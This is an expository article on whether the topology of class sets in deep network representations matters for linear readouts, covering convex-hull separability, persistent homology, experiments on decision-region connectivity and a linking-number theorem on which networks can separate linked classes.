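# Does the topology of class regions matter for linear readouts of deep network representations?

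## Representations, class sets and linear readouts

A deep neural network is a chain of simple functions, called layers, that turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers and then into an answer. When the task is to sort inputs into classes, the last step is usually a linear classifier, which divides the space of those numbers with flat boundaries. In that space, the inputs of one class, such as all photographs of cats, form a shape. Topology studies the properties a shape keeps when it is stretched or bent without tearing, such as how many pieces it has and whether it has holes. Whether these properties matter to a linear classifier depends on which of several questions one is asking.

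### From inputs to scores

A typical layer takes a vector h and computes σ(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. Two common choices for σ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, which maps every number to one between −1 and 1. The resulting coordinates are the layer's activations, and together they form a vector z, the *representation* of the input at that layer. A layer with 512 units represents each input as a point in 512-dimensional space.

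The *class set* is the set of representations of every input that belongs to the class. For handwritten digits there are ten class sets. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, argue for studying the whole set, whereas popular accounts tend to follow a single cat picture through the layers. In practice, researchers have only a finite sample of a class set, a few thousand points from what is presumably a continuous shape, so any statement about the pieces or holes of that shape is an inference from the sample.

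A *linear readout* gives each class k a weight vector wₖ and an offset bₖ. It scores a representation z for each class as wₖ·z + bₖ, the sum of the products of matching coordinates plus the offset, and picks the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Class 1 scores higher than class 2 exactly when (w₁ − w₂)·z + (b₁ − b₂) is positive. The boundary between them is therefore a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in the plane or a plane in three dimensions.

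A *linear probe* is a linear readout used to examine the representations in a trained network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, froze a trained network and fitted a separate probe to the representations at each layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the input was wrong on 99% of validation images; the error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. As Alain and Bengio point out, ordinary training directly pushes only the final layer to make classes linearly separable, so the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product. Probes have since become a standard tool for language models too. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list work that used them to decode the depth of words in a syntax tree, the truthfulness of statements,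 and coordinates in space and time.

### Separability, hulls and margin

Two class sets A and B are *linearly separable* if, for some w and b, w·z + b is positive for every z in A and negative for every z in B.

In a simple example, class A consists of the points (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and class B consists of (4, 0), (4, 2) and (3, 1). They form two triangles whose tips point at each other across a gap, with the vertical line x = 2 down the middle. These triangles are the *convex hulls* of the classes. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, and the convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. In the plane, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

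The *margin* is the distance from the separating hyperplane to the nearest point of either class. The distance from the hyperplane to a point z is |w·z + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The line x = 2 has a margin of 1, because both tips lie one unit away from it. The line x = 1.5 also separates the classes, but its margin is only 0.5.

Moving the tip of B, one of the six points, from (3, 1) to (0.5, 1) puts it inside the triangle of A. No line then separates the classes, because any line with the three corners of A on one side has the whole triangle on that side. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, define a graded measure for such cases. They find the half-space that contains all of A and as few points of B as possible, divide the number of B's points in it by the number of points in A, and subtract the result from 1. Separable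 classes therefore score 1. In this example the half-space contains one point of B, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Wei and colleagues also prove that the score stays the same under any map z ↦ Mz + c that keeps distinct points distinct. So a layer's weights and offsets cannot separate two entangled classes on their own. They can only move the classes to where the nonlinear function σ separates them.

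The six points here are a sample. A hyperplane that separates two samples may not separate the full class sets they were drawn from. Most theorems on this subject concern the full sets, while the experiments concern samples.

### Pieces, loops and voids

Two shapes have the same topology if a *homeomorphism*, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse, takes one to the other. The usual summary of a shape's topology is its *Betti numbers*. The number β₀ counts connected pieces, β₁ independent loops around holes, and β₂ enclosed voids; higher Betti numbers count higher-dimensional holes.

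| Shape | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (filled) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere (hollow surface) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two separate discs | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Betti numbers are a coarse summary. A thin circle, a broad flat ring and a solid doughnut all have the list 1, 1, 0. Betti numbers also do not depend on size or distance, so they do not measure a margin, which is a distance. A disc a millimetre across has the same Betti numbers as one a kilometre across, and two separate discs count as two pieces however wide the gap between them.

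### Estimating topology from a handful of points

By itself, a sample of n points has n pieces and no holes, so *persistent homology* thickens the points. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (Chazal and Michel, 2017) describes this as growing a ball around each point. When balls from two pieces meet, the pieces merge and one of them "dies". When a chain of balls closes around a gap, a loop is "born", and it dies once the balls have filled the gap. The output is a barcode with one bar for each piece or hole. Each bar runs from the radius at which the feature is born to the radius at which it dies.

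For example, balls growing around the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 form four separate pieces while their radius is below 0.5. At 0.5, neighbouring balls touch, which joins the pieces into one and creates a loop around the empty middle. At about 0.707, half the diagonal, the balls reach the centre and the loop disappears.

Software usually replaces the balls with a network of connections. Naitzat and colleagues use a common version, the Vietoris–Rips complex, which at scale ε joins any group of points whose pairwise distances are all at most 2ε. Two points make an edge, three make a filled triangle, and so on. Holes can then be counted with linear algebra. A matrix ∂ₖ records the boundary of each k-dimensional building block, and βₖ equals the dimension of the null space of ∂ₖ minus the rank of ∂ₖ₊₁, which is the number of independent closed cycles minus the number that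 are filled in. At ε = 0.5 the square has four edges and no triangles. The matrix ∂₁ has rank 3, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1 independent, unfilled cycle, so β₁ = 1. At ε ≈ 0.707 the diagonals become edges, triangles fill the middle, and β₁ falls to 0.

The number of pieces and loops in the four points depends on the scale. Analysts generally trust long bars and treat short ones as noise, but the lengths depend on the units of each coordinate. If we double the square's width, the short sides still join at 0.5, but the long sides join only at 1, and the loop lasts from 1 to about 1.118. At a scale of 0.6, the original square is one piece with a loop, while the stretched version is two pieces with no loop. The stretch doesn't change what a linear readout can separate, because halving the weight on that coordinate gives every point its old score.

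Naitzat and colleagues cite a theorem by Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger that gives conditions under which the estimate is right. The thickened sample is guaranteed to have the same holes as the underlying smooth shape if the sample is dense enough and the scale is small enough relative to how sharply the shape curves or how close it comes to itself. We can check these conditions for a simulated ring, but not for the representations of all cat photographs, because nobody knows the curvature of that set and its smoothness is an assumption.

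### A shape by itself and a shape in its surroundings

Betti numbers describe a set's *intrinsic* topology, which does not depend on where the set lies. *Extrinsic* topology concerns how sets lie in the space around them. For example, a disc on a sheet of paper can lie beside a ring or inside the ring's hole. Both shapes have the same Betti numbers in either arrangement, but a line can separate them only when the disc is beside the ring, because any line with the whole ring on one side has the ring's hole on that side too.

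*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) draws this distinction with two closed curves in three-dimensional space. Each ring has the same Betti numbers, one piece and one loop, whether the two rings lie apart or interlock like links of a chain. Their linking number, an integer that counts how many times one curve winds through the other, is 0 when they lie apart and 1 or −1 when they interlock. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) similarly divides the literature on trained networks into work on the topology of one class region at a time, which Naitzat and colleagues track from layer to layer, and work on the interaction between several regions.

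### Olah's picture of layers as deformations

Much of the interest in the topology of class regions goes back to Chris Olah's blog essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). The essay looks at networks small enough to draw and pictures each layer as a continuous deformation of space. In one example, the layers bend and stretch two intertwined spirals, one per class, until a straight line can separate them.

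The picture comes with a theorem. Consider a tanh layer with as many outputs as inputs. If its weight matrix W is invertible, then multiplying by W, shifting by b and applying tanh are each homeomorphisms onto their images, and so is the whole layer. It stretches and squashes space but never cuts or folds it. (ReLU falls outside this theorem, because it sends all negative numbers to the same value.)

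Olah then took a disc of radius 1/3 as class A and a surrounding ring, from radius 2/3 to radius 1, as class B. No network of this kind whose layers are all two units wide can classify the two perfectly, however many layers it has. If every weight matrix is invertible, A stays surrounded by B and no line can separate them. A non-invertible matrix flattens the plane onto a line or a point, so points of A land on points of B. This rules out only perfect classification, and the network Olah trained still reached about 80% accuracy.

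A third unit makes the problem easy. For example, a hand-made third coordinate, x² + y², lifts every point of the disc to a height below 1/9 and every point of the ring to a height above 4/9, so a horizontal plane at height 1/4 separates them. The lift is a homeomorphism onto its image, so the ring still has its hole (β₁ = 1), but a linear readout now makes no mistakes.

Olah was unsure how much of this carries over to real data. He doubted that the set of cat images surrounds the set of dog images, but found higher-dimensional versions of linking more plausible. He also wondered whether linear separability was too strict a requirement for a network. When he replaced the final linear layer of some digit classifiers with a rule that labels a point by its nearest neighbours, the test error fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points from 1%. This was a small gain in an informal experiment, and networks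 he trained directly for the nearest-neighbour rule did worse, with errors of 4% at best.

### Three questions

Talk of networks "untangling" their classes tends to run together three questions that can have different answers.

Topology can stop the layers before the readout from making two classes linearly separable, depending on the network's architecture as much as on how the classes lie relative to each other when they enter those layers. For Olah's disc and ring, it prevents separation at width two but not at width three.

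The lifted ring shows that a hyperplane can separate classes without error even when one of them has a hole. Topology might still affect how well a readout fitted to a finite sample classifies new inputs, which depends partly on the margin and the spread of each class. Whether classes with holes or several pieces tend to have worse margins is an empirical question.

Topology may tell an interpreter, someone trying to work out what a network computes from its activations, something that a linear readout does not. If a class consists of pictures of one cup turned through a full circle, its representations may well form a loop, with position along the loop corresponding to the angle. A readout that returns only "cup" discards the angle. Some current work pursues structure of this kind. *Learning Coherent Representations* (2026), for example, proposes training networks so that the space of their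 features has the same topology as the space of their samples. In a May 2025 discussion of the essay *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), which builds on his own, Olah wrote that after a decade he had not made much progress with topology. He had done better with the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in representation space, and with tracing how such concepts connect into circuits. He added that linear representations do not necessarily conflict with the idea that data lie on curved, lower-dimensional surfaces.

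## What a separating hyperplane requires of the shape of classes

Olah's lifted ring kept its hole, and a plane still separated it from the disc. In general, a hyperplane can separate two class sets exactly when their convex hulls do not overlap. A convex hull is always a single piece without holes, so holes and gaps in the sets themselves do not affect whether a hyperplane can separate them.

### The convex-hull criterion

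The rule holds for *compact* sets, which are bounded and include their own boundary. Every finite sample is compact. A full class set is also compact if its inputs form a compact set, because a network's layers are continuous and continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets. This assumption seems harmless for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Suppose first that a hyperplane separates A from B, so that the score w·z + b is positive on A and negative on B. Any point in the hull of A is a weighted average of points of A, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it is positive too. Likewise, every point in the hull of B has a negative score, so the two hulls are disjoint.

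Now suppose that the hulls are disjoint. The proof uses the fact, given in the lecture notes *Basic Properties of Convex Sets*, that the hull of a compact set is compact. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, by which every point of a hull in m dimensions is a weighted average of at most m + 1 points of the original set. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

1. Since the hulls are compact and disjoint, there is a point p in the hull of A and a point q in the hull of B that are as close as any two such points can be, at some distance d greater than 0.
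2. Let w = p − q, and draw the hyperplane that crosses the segment from p to q at its midpoint, at right angles.
3. Suppose some point z in the hull of A lay further towards B than p does, so that w·(z − p) is negative. The whole segment from p to z belongs to the hull. A point a small fraction t of the way along it has squared distance d² + 2t w·(z − p) + t²‖z − p‖² from q, which is less than d² when t is small enough. But p and q were the closest pair, so there is no such z.
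4. The whole hull of A therefore lies at least d/2 from the hyperplane on p's side. By the same argument, the hull of B lies at least d/2 away on the other side.

The proof also shows that the largest possible margin is d/2. If a hyperplane separates the hulls with margin m, each hull lies at least m from it, so p and q must be at least 2m apart.

Without compactness the rule can fail. The region on or below the line y = 0 and the region on or above the curve y = 1/x, for positive x, are convex and disjoint. But the gap shrinks towards zero as x grows, and no line has the two regions strictly on opposite sides.

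Carathéodory's theorem also implies that if the hulls of two classes share a point, at most m + 1 points from each class are enough to show it. A sharper classical result reduces the total to m + 2. In the plane, then, every failure of linear separability can be shown with at most four points. Leaving aside borderline cases, either one class has a point inside a triangle formed by three points of the other, or a segment between two points of one class crosses a segment between two points of the other. Four isolated points have no loops, so a hole is never needed to explain why a line fails to separate two classes.

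### Why Betti numbers do not decide separability

The hull criterion is entirely about position, which Betti numbers ignore. The same pair of shapes can therefore fall on either side of it.

| Class A | Class B | Separable if | Not separable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring (one piece, one loop) | Ring (one piece, one loop) | The rings lie on opposite sides of a plane | One ring lies inside the other, in the same plane |
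| Crescent (one piece, no loop) | Crescent (one piece, no loop) | The crescents lie side by side | A tip of each reaches into the hollow of the other |
| Two discs (two pieces) | Disc (one piece) | Both discs of A lie to the left of B | B lies between the two discs of A |

Two crescents show that classes without holes may still not be linearly separable. Let A be a slightly thickened copy of the upper half of the unit circle around (0, 0), and let B be a slightly thickened copy of the lower half of the unit circle around (1, 0.5). They don't touch, but one tip of B is at (0, 0.5), inside the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which all belong to A. So no line separates the crescents, although each is topologically a disc.

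Suppose class A consists of two discs of radius 0.5, centered at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and class B is a single disc of the same size. No line separates the classes when B is centered at (0, 0), but the line x = 4.5 does when B is centered at (6, 0). Moving B makes the classes linearly separable without changing any Betti number.

No combination of Betti numbers rules out linear separability, because any two bounded sets can be made separable by translating one far enough away, which does not change its topology. Trivial topology does not guarantee separability either, as the crescents show. Disjoint compact convex sets are always separable, but convexity is a much stronger condition than having one piece and no holes.

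Some of the literature uses a looser notion of separation than a linear readout requires. Hajij and Istvan (2021), in *Topological Deep Learning*, count a map as separating the classes if it sends each class into its own topological disc and the discs do not overlap. These discs may bend, so the interlocked crescents already meet this standard.

### A disc inside a ring

Let class A be a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, and let class B be the ring between radii 2 and 3 around the same centre. No line separates them, because the origin is in A and lies halfway between (−2, 0) and (2, 0), which are both in B.

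Removing the ring's hole does not necessarily make the classes linearly separable. Cutting a narrow slit through the ring turns it into a C shape, so β₁ falls from 1 to 0, but there is still no separating line if the slit misses (−2, 0) and (2, 0).

With the ring left whole, both classes can be lifted as in Olah's example, using the map (x, y) ↦ (x, y, x² + y²). This bends the plane into a bowl, with the disc at heights from 0 to 1 and the ring from 4 to 9. A horizontal plane at height 2.5 separates them, with a margin of 1.5 on both sides.

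No other plane gives a larger margin. The hull of the lifted disc contains (0, 0, 1), the center of the disc's rim, and the hull of the lifted ring contains (0, 0, 4), the center of the ring's lowest circle. These two points are 3 apart, so the margin cannot exceed 1.5. Neither point belongs to a class set. The closest points of the class sets, such as (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 4), are about 3.16 apart, which is larger than the distance between the hulls that determines the margin.

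As before, the lift is a homeomorphism onto its image, so both classes keep their Betti numbers.

A map can also separate the classes by destroying their topology. The map (x, y) ↦ x² + y² sends the disc to the interval from 0 to 1 and the ring to the interval from 4 to 9, which removes the ring's loop. Hajij and Istvan prove more generally that, for any two disjoint compact classes, some continuous function equals 0 on one and 1 on the other, and so collapses each class to a point, whatever its shape. One such function is the distance to the first class divided by the sum of the distances to both.

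Hajij and Istvan also trained a small ReLU network on points from an annulus with two labels. Its layers widen the two input coordinates to five and later narrow them to two. In their pictures, the third layer flattens the data towards a curve, and later layers merge two parts of one class that the other class had separated. They describe this merging as necessary to bring both parts to the same place. Merging works, but a linear readout does not require it, because two separate pieces can lie on the same side of a hyperplane.

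So classification does not in general require simpler class sets. Removing a hole may not make the classes separable, as the slit ring shows, and the lift makes them separable with the hole still there. Whether trained networks tend to simplify their classes anyway is an empirical question.

### The sufficiency argument

If a readout needs only linear separability, then the topology of the class sets should not affect its accuracy once the sets are separable. For a readout with fixed weights, this follows from three premises.

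1. A linear readout's answer depends only on the scores it gives to the classes.
2. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the answer matches the label. It depends only on the scores and the labels.
3. The shape of a class set, including its topology, can change while every score stays the same.

It follows that such changes of shape leave accuracy the same.

The first two premises are true by definition, and the third follows from counting dimensions. In a ResNet-50 that sorts images into ten classes, for example, the readout acts on 2,048 coordinates. The choice of class depends only on differences between the ten scores, and at most nine of these are independent. So a representation can move in at least 2,039 independent directions without changing the predicted class. A class set could contract, break into pieces or close into a loop along those directions.

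The disc and ring are a small example of this. The readout at height 2.5 gives the score x² + y² − 2.5, which is positive for the ring and negative for the disc. The score is the same whether the representation is the lifted point in three dimensions or just its height. The ring class has a hole in the three-dimensional representation but not in the one-dimensional one, yet the margin is the same and the readout makes no errors in either.

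*On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, 2024) models two classes as smooth, compact, curved surfaces. It calls a representation linearly separable if some weight vector gives every point on one surface a lower score than every point on the other, by at least a fixed gap. This definition doesn't limit the number of holes in a surface or require the surface to be a single piece.

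The argument shows only that a fixed readout's accuracy does not depend on topology once the scores are given. It takes the representations as given, and the layers that produce them may still face a topological obstacle such as linking. Topology and accuracy could also be correlated, because training could change both together.

### When the readout has to be learned

The main objection is that a training procedure has to find the right weights from a finite sample, and people then use them on new inputs. The fixed readout at height 2.5 ignores the x and y coordinates, but a readout trained on only a few points may give those coordinates nonzero weight.

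Suppose the training sample has one point from each class: (2, 0) from the ring and (−1, 0) from the disc. After the lift these become (2, 0, 4) and (−1, 0, 1). The plane that separates them with the largest margin passes through their midpoint and has the equation x + h = 3, where h is the height. The ring's point (−2, 0, 4) has x + h = 2, so the learned readout assigns it to the disc. If the representation is the height alone, the training points are 4 and 1, the threshold is 2.5, and the readout makes no errors. Both representations allow a perfect readout with the same margin, but these two examples are enough to find one only when the representation is the height alone.

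This limits the sufficiency argument, but it does not show that the hole causes the error. We can close the hole by adding to the ring class a flat disc of radius 2 at height 4, stretched across the ring's lowest circle. The disc was already part of the hull, so the hulls, the separating planes and the best margin are unchanged, while β₁ drops to 0. The readout learned from the two points still misclassifies (−2, 0, 4). The error comes from the ring's spread in the x direction relative to the margin, combined with having so few samples.

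Wang partly answers the objection by analysing logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear readout, on representations learned from unlabelled data. The error rate depended mainly on how well the representation separated the classes, and much less on the number of labelled examples. The classical method he studied learns a separable representation from n unlabelled points on surfaces of dimension d if the gap between the surfaces is well above (log n / n)^(1/d). This condition depends on distance, dimension and sample size, but not on Betti numbers. The result covers only certain methods under one model of the data, so it does not guarantee the same for every readout or network.

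Topology could still matter indirectly if classes with loops or several pieces tend to be wider or to have smaller margins. The hull criterion does not determine whether they do.

### Class sets, readout regions and preimages

Discussions of the "shape of a class" often switch between three objects. The *class set* is the set of representations of the class's actual members, and it can take any shape. The readout's *decision region* is the part of representation space where that class gets the highest score. The *preimage* of this region is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it.

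The decision regions of a linear readout are always convex, as the textbook chapter *Linear Models for Classification* proves. At any point between two points in the region of class k, each class's score is a weighted average of its scores at the two ends, with the same weights for every class. Class k has the highest score at both ends, so it also has the highest score at every point in between. The region is therefore a single piece without holes, whether or not the readout has been trained.

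A half-space is convex, but the class set inside it can have any shape. The lifted ring, for example, lies in the half-space above height 2.5 and still has its hole.

The set of inputs that map into a convex region, its preimage, need not be convex. In the original plane, the preimage of that half-space is everything more than √2.5 ≈ 1.58 from the centre, so it has a hole. A preimage can also be in separate pieces. If the input is a single number x and the representation is (x, x²), then a readout that accepts every point with second coordinate above 1 has a convex region, but its preimage consists of the numbers below −1 and the numbers above 1. The straight segment from (−2, 4) to (2, 4) stays inside the readout's region, but only its endpoints represent inputs.

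Some architectures do force the preimages to be connected. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved this for networks whose layers never get wider from the input onwards, provided that each weight matrix has full rank and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and able to take every real value. (Neither ReLU nor tanh takes every real value.) The proof works backwards from the readout's region, which is connected. The inputs that a full-rank, non-widening matrix sends to any one point form a flat, connected set, so the preimage of a connected region under each layer is also connected. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, point out that results of this kind limit what narrow networks can express. Such a network can still give the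 same label to two distant clusters, but only if a path of inputs with that label joins them.

### Paths and loops in input space

For large image classifiers, which do not meet these conditions, the evidence is experimental. The best-known study, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), tests whether an image classifier divides each label into many small, disconnected regions, as many people believed at the time, or gives it one large region. The main test network was CaffeNet, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

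Their algorithm starts with two images that get the same label and tries the straight path between them, a gradual blend of one image into the other. If some blends get a different label, it takes the midpoint, shifts it by the smallest amount that restores the label, and repeats the procedure on each half. It checks each path at points spaced about 1/10,000 of the distance between the two original images.

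They ran it on 1,000 pairs in each of three settings: two real images, a real image and an adversarial one (an image from another class with a small change that makes the network give it the first image's label), and a real image and random noise altered in the same way. The results suggested that a path always exists. On average, the paths had about 10 intermediate points and were only 0.01% longer than a straight line. A path with a single bend in the middle would be that much longer if the bend were off the line by about 0.7% of the distance between the endpoints. Three other networks gave similar results.

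But the regions were not convex. A random blend of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, and blends of more images stayed inside less often. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that blends of five or more images usually fell outside. It also notes that checking many points along a path does not formally prove that the whole path stays inside.

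Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, extended the search to hidden layers. They tested 25 pairs of images from the same class, using a ResNet-50 tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

| Where the path runs | Straight path works | Only a curved path works |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | 19 | 6 |
| An early hidden layer | 14 | 11 |
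| Last layer before the readout | 25 | 0 |

Gu and Borovykh took the last row as evidence that depth disentangles the classes. But the readout's region is convex, so the score must be 25 out of 25 once the network labels both ends of each path correctly. An untrained network would get the same score on any pairs it happened to label alike. Comparing the other two rows is more informative, since the early layer had fewer straight paths than the input, though 25 pairs are too few to support a strong conclusion.

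Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, set a stricter test by requiring the network's loss, a measure of how far its output is from the target label, to stay low along the path. For two real images of one class, slightly adjusting the blend with the highest loss was often enough to produce a low-loss path with a single bend. Paths from real to adversarial images were harder to repair. Across 5,000 pairs of each kind, the median peak loss on the straight path was 1.79 between real images and 5.99 between a real and an adversarial image.

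They also found connecting paths in untrained networks and conjectured that connectivity is a general effect of high-dimensional geometry. They sketched a proof based on percolation theory, which studies when randomly open sites join into one large cluster. If they are right, finding a connected region in input space is weak evidence about what a network has learned.

A connected region can have holes, even in high-dimensional space. If we remove a flat subspace with two dimensions fewer than the space around it, such as a line from three-dimensional space, the rest stays connected, but a loop around the gap cannot shrink to a point. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for such loops. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a closed loop, using the path-finding method of Fawzi and colleagues,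 then tried to span the loop with a surface that stays inside the region. Their program divides the surface into a mesh, moves mesh points with the wrong label back into the region, and refines the mesh until its patches are about half a grey level across.

The program filled all 6,000 loops that the researchers tried in six ImageNet classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones. It may have left the others unfilled only because it reached its limit. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because an untrained network gave nearly every image the same label, and the researchers had to adjust its scores to get more than one region to study.

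The method was tested on an artificial region with a known hole, where it should fail to fill a loop around the hole. It left the loop unfilled at every tested radius of half a grey level or more, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less. So the evidence favours regions without holes at that resolution, for the loops sampled.

These results do not show whether the class sets have a simple topology in representation space. The experiments cover everything a network labels "puma", which includes blends and altered noise as well as photographs of pumas. A path between two puma photographs can pass through images that show no animal. The images that do show pumas could therefore form several separate clusters inside one connected region.

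If a class is connected in input space and the network labels all of it correctly, then the class lies within a single connected piece of the region, because any path within the class is also within the region. Its representations are connected too, since continuous layers keep connected sets connected. But the class can be disconnected or have holes even when the region is connected and has none. For example, pictures of a cup turned through a full circle may form a loop even if the network also labels as "cup" every blend that fills the loop in.

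## Linked classes and the networks that can separate them

The layers before a linear readout have to bring the classes to opposite sides of a hyperplane, and some networks cannot do this for some classes, whatever their weights. The strongest example is from Ren and Lim, who proved that narrow networks of a common type can never separate two classes that are linked like rings in a chain. The obstacle is how the classes lie relative to each other, which cannot be determined from the Betti numbers of each class.

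### The linking number of two rings

The main example is the Hopf link. Ring X consists of the points (cos t, sin t, 0), so it lies flat around the origin. Ring Y consists of the points (1 + cos s, 0, sin s), so it stands upright around (1, 0, 0).

We can find the linking number by stretching a disc across X and adding +1 each time Y passes up through it and −1 each time Y passes down. Y crosses the plane of X at (0, 0, 0), which is inside the disc, and at (2, 0, 0), which is outside. It therefore passes through the disc once, and the linking number is 1 or −1, depending on the direction of travel around each ring. If we move Y three units to the right, both crossings fall outside the disc and the linking number is 0.

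The general definition uses directions. For each x on X and y on Y, the vector (x − y)/‖x − y‖ is a point on the unit sphere. As x and y run over the two rings, these points sweep across the sphere, and the linking number is the net number of times they cover it. Gauss's formula computes this as an integral over both rings:

link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮ ∮ (x − y) · (dx × dy) / ‖x − y‖³

The result is always an integer, and it varies continuously as the rings move, as long as they don't touch. An integer that varies continuously cannot change, so the linking number can change only if the rings touch.

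The definition extends to closed surfaces of dimensions m and n in d-dimensional space when m + n + 1 = d. Two rings in ordinary space meet this condition (1 + 1 + 1 = 3), and so do a point and a circle in the plane (0 + 1 + 1 = 2), where the linking number counts how often the circle winds around the point. Olah's disc inside a ring contains such a point and circle. Two hollow spheres can link in five dimensions (2 + 2 + 1 = 5), although neither lies inside the other.

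### Separated rings are never linked

If a plane separates X from Y, their linking number is 0. To see this, let p be a point on X's side, and shrink X to p by moving each point x to (1 − t)x + tp as t goes from 0 to 1. Half-spaces are convex, so X stays on its own side throughout. Y can be shrunk to a point q on the other side in the same way. X and Y never meet, so their linking number doesn't change. At the end, the only direction from Y to X is the one from q to p, and a single direction does not cover a sphere, so the linking number is 0.

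Classes that are not linked can still be linearly inseparable. Two concentric rings in the same plane have linking number 0, but the inner ring lies in the convex hull of the outer one, so no plane separates them. The hull criterion covers every case of inseparability, while linking covers only some. The linking number is useful because we can track it through the layers of a network.

### The impossibility theorem, layer by layer

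The theorem requires the class sets M and N to be disjoint, closed, oriented surfaces of dimensions m and n in d-dimensional space, with m + n + 1 = d and a nonzero linking number. (A closed surface is bounded and has no edge, like a circle or a sphere.) The network must be a plain chain of layers, each at most d units wide. Each layer applies an affine map (a matrix and an offset), then a continuous monotonic function to each coordinate separately. A monotonic function never switches between rising and falling; ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify. Under these conditions, no choice of weights or depth makes M and N linearly separable.

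To prove this, Ren and Lim follow M and N through the layers. If a layer sends a point of M and a point of N to the same point, every later layer does too, and separation fails. Otherwise, each step of the network is one of three kinds.

1. An invertible affine map is a homeomorphism of the whole space. It preserves the linking number, except that a mirror reflection reverses the sign.
2. For a monotonic activation σ, let every point x slide in a straight line to σ(x), so that it is at (1 − t)x + tσ(x) at time t. Any x in M and y in N differ in some coordinate, say xᵢ < yᵢ. If σ is increasing or flat, then σ(xᵢ) ≤ σ(yᵢ), so x stays below y in that coordinate at every time before t = 1. At t = 1 the points have reached the layer's output, where by assumption nothing collides. The linking number is therefore unchanged. A decreasing function adds a reflection, which reverses the sign.
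3. A non-invertible affine map ignores some direction v, so moving a point along v does not change its image. Suppose the images of M and N are disjoint. Slide N along v until a hyperplane separates it from M. N cannot hit M on the way, because a point of M would then have the same image as a point of N. The linking number is thus still nonzero, yet the classes are separated, which is impossible. So a non-invertible map always makes linked classes collide.

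The linking number is therefore nonzero after every layer, whereas separated classes need it to be 0.

Olah's argument left out ReLU because ReLU is not one-to-one. This proof covers ReLU because it requires only that σ is nondecreasing. Older theorems on narrow networks do not rule out separating the two interlocked rings of a Hopf link. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* proves that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of a decision region extends to infinity. Such a network therefore cannot separate a disc from a ring around it, because the disc's region would have to cross the ring to reach infinity. But a region can contain one ring of a Hopf link and extend to infinity without touching the other.

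### Folding

The second step of the proof fails if the activation function both falls and rises. For example, the absolute value maps two points that differ in only one coordinate, with values −2 and 1, to distinct points with values 2 and 1. But as t goes from 0 to 1, the first value moves along −2 + 4t while the second stays at 1, so the points collide at t = 3/4. Such a collision can change the linking number, even though the classes are disjoint before and after the layer.

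Ren and Lim call this operation folding and give a sequence of folds that separates the Hopf link. They first rotate the link so that X is (cos t, sin t, 0) and Y is (0, 1 + cos s, sin s).

1. Replace y with |y|. This leaves Y alone and folds X onto a half-circle, (cos t, |sin t|, 0).
2. Replace y with 1 − y, which is an affine map.
3. Replace every coordinate with its absolute value. X becomes (|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and Y becomes (0, |cos s|, |sin s|).

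The first fold brings the linking number to 0, because X now runs through Y and back along the same arc. After the last step, y + z − x is at most 0 on X and at least 1 on Y, so the plane y + z − x = 1/2 separates them. The folds also remove the loops by turning both rings into arcs, although Olah's lifted ring showed that separation does not require removing them.

A residual network can fold with ordinary ReLU units. Each block has a *skip connection*, which adds the block's input to the output of its layers. If the layers compute 2ReLU(−x), the block returns x + 2ReLU(−x). This is x for positive x and x − 2x = −x for negative x, so the block returns |x|.

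GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU, dip below zero before they rise, so they can fold data without a skip connection once an affine layer has moved the data into the dip. *Attention*, the operation that mixes information between positions in a sequence in a transformer, can also fold. Ren and Lim enter the same coordinate x at two positions with different position labels. With the weights they give, the output is x + 1/(1 + e^(25x + 3.5)), which falls as x goes from about −0.27 to −0.01, then rises. The output resembles |x| only near zero, but an affine map can first shrink the data to fit. Their construction omits the skip connections of a real transformer, which would allow folding anyway.

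| Change to the classes | Invertible networks | Narrow monotonic networks | Narrow networks that fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge separate pieces | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fill a hole | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlink two classes | No | No | Yes |

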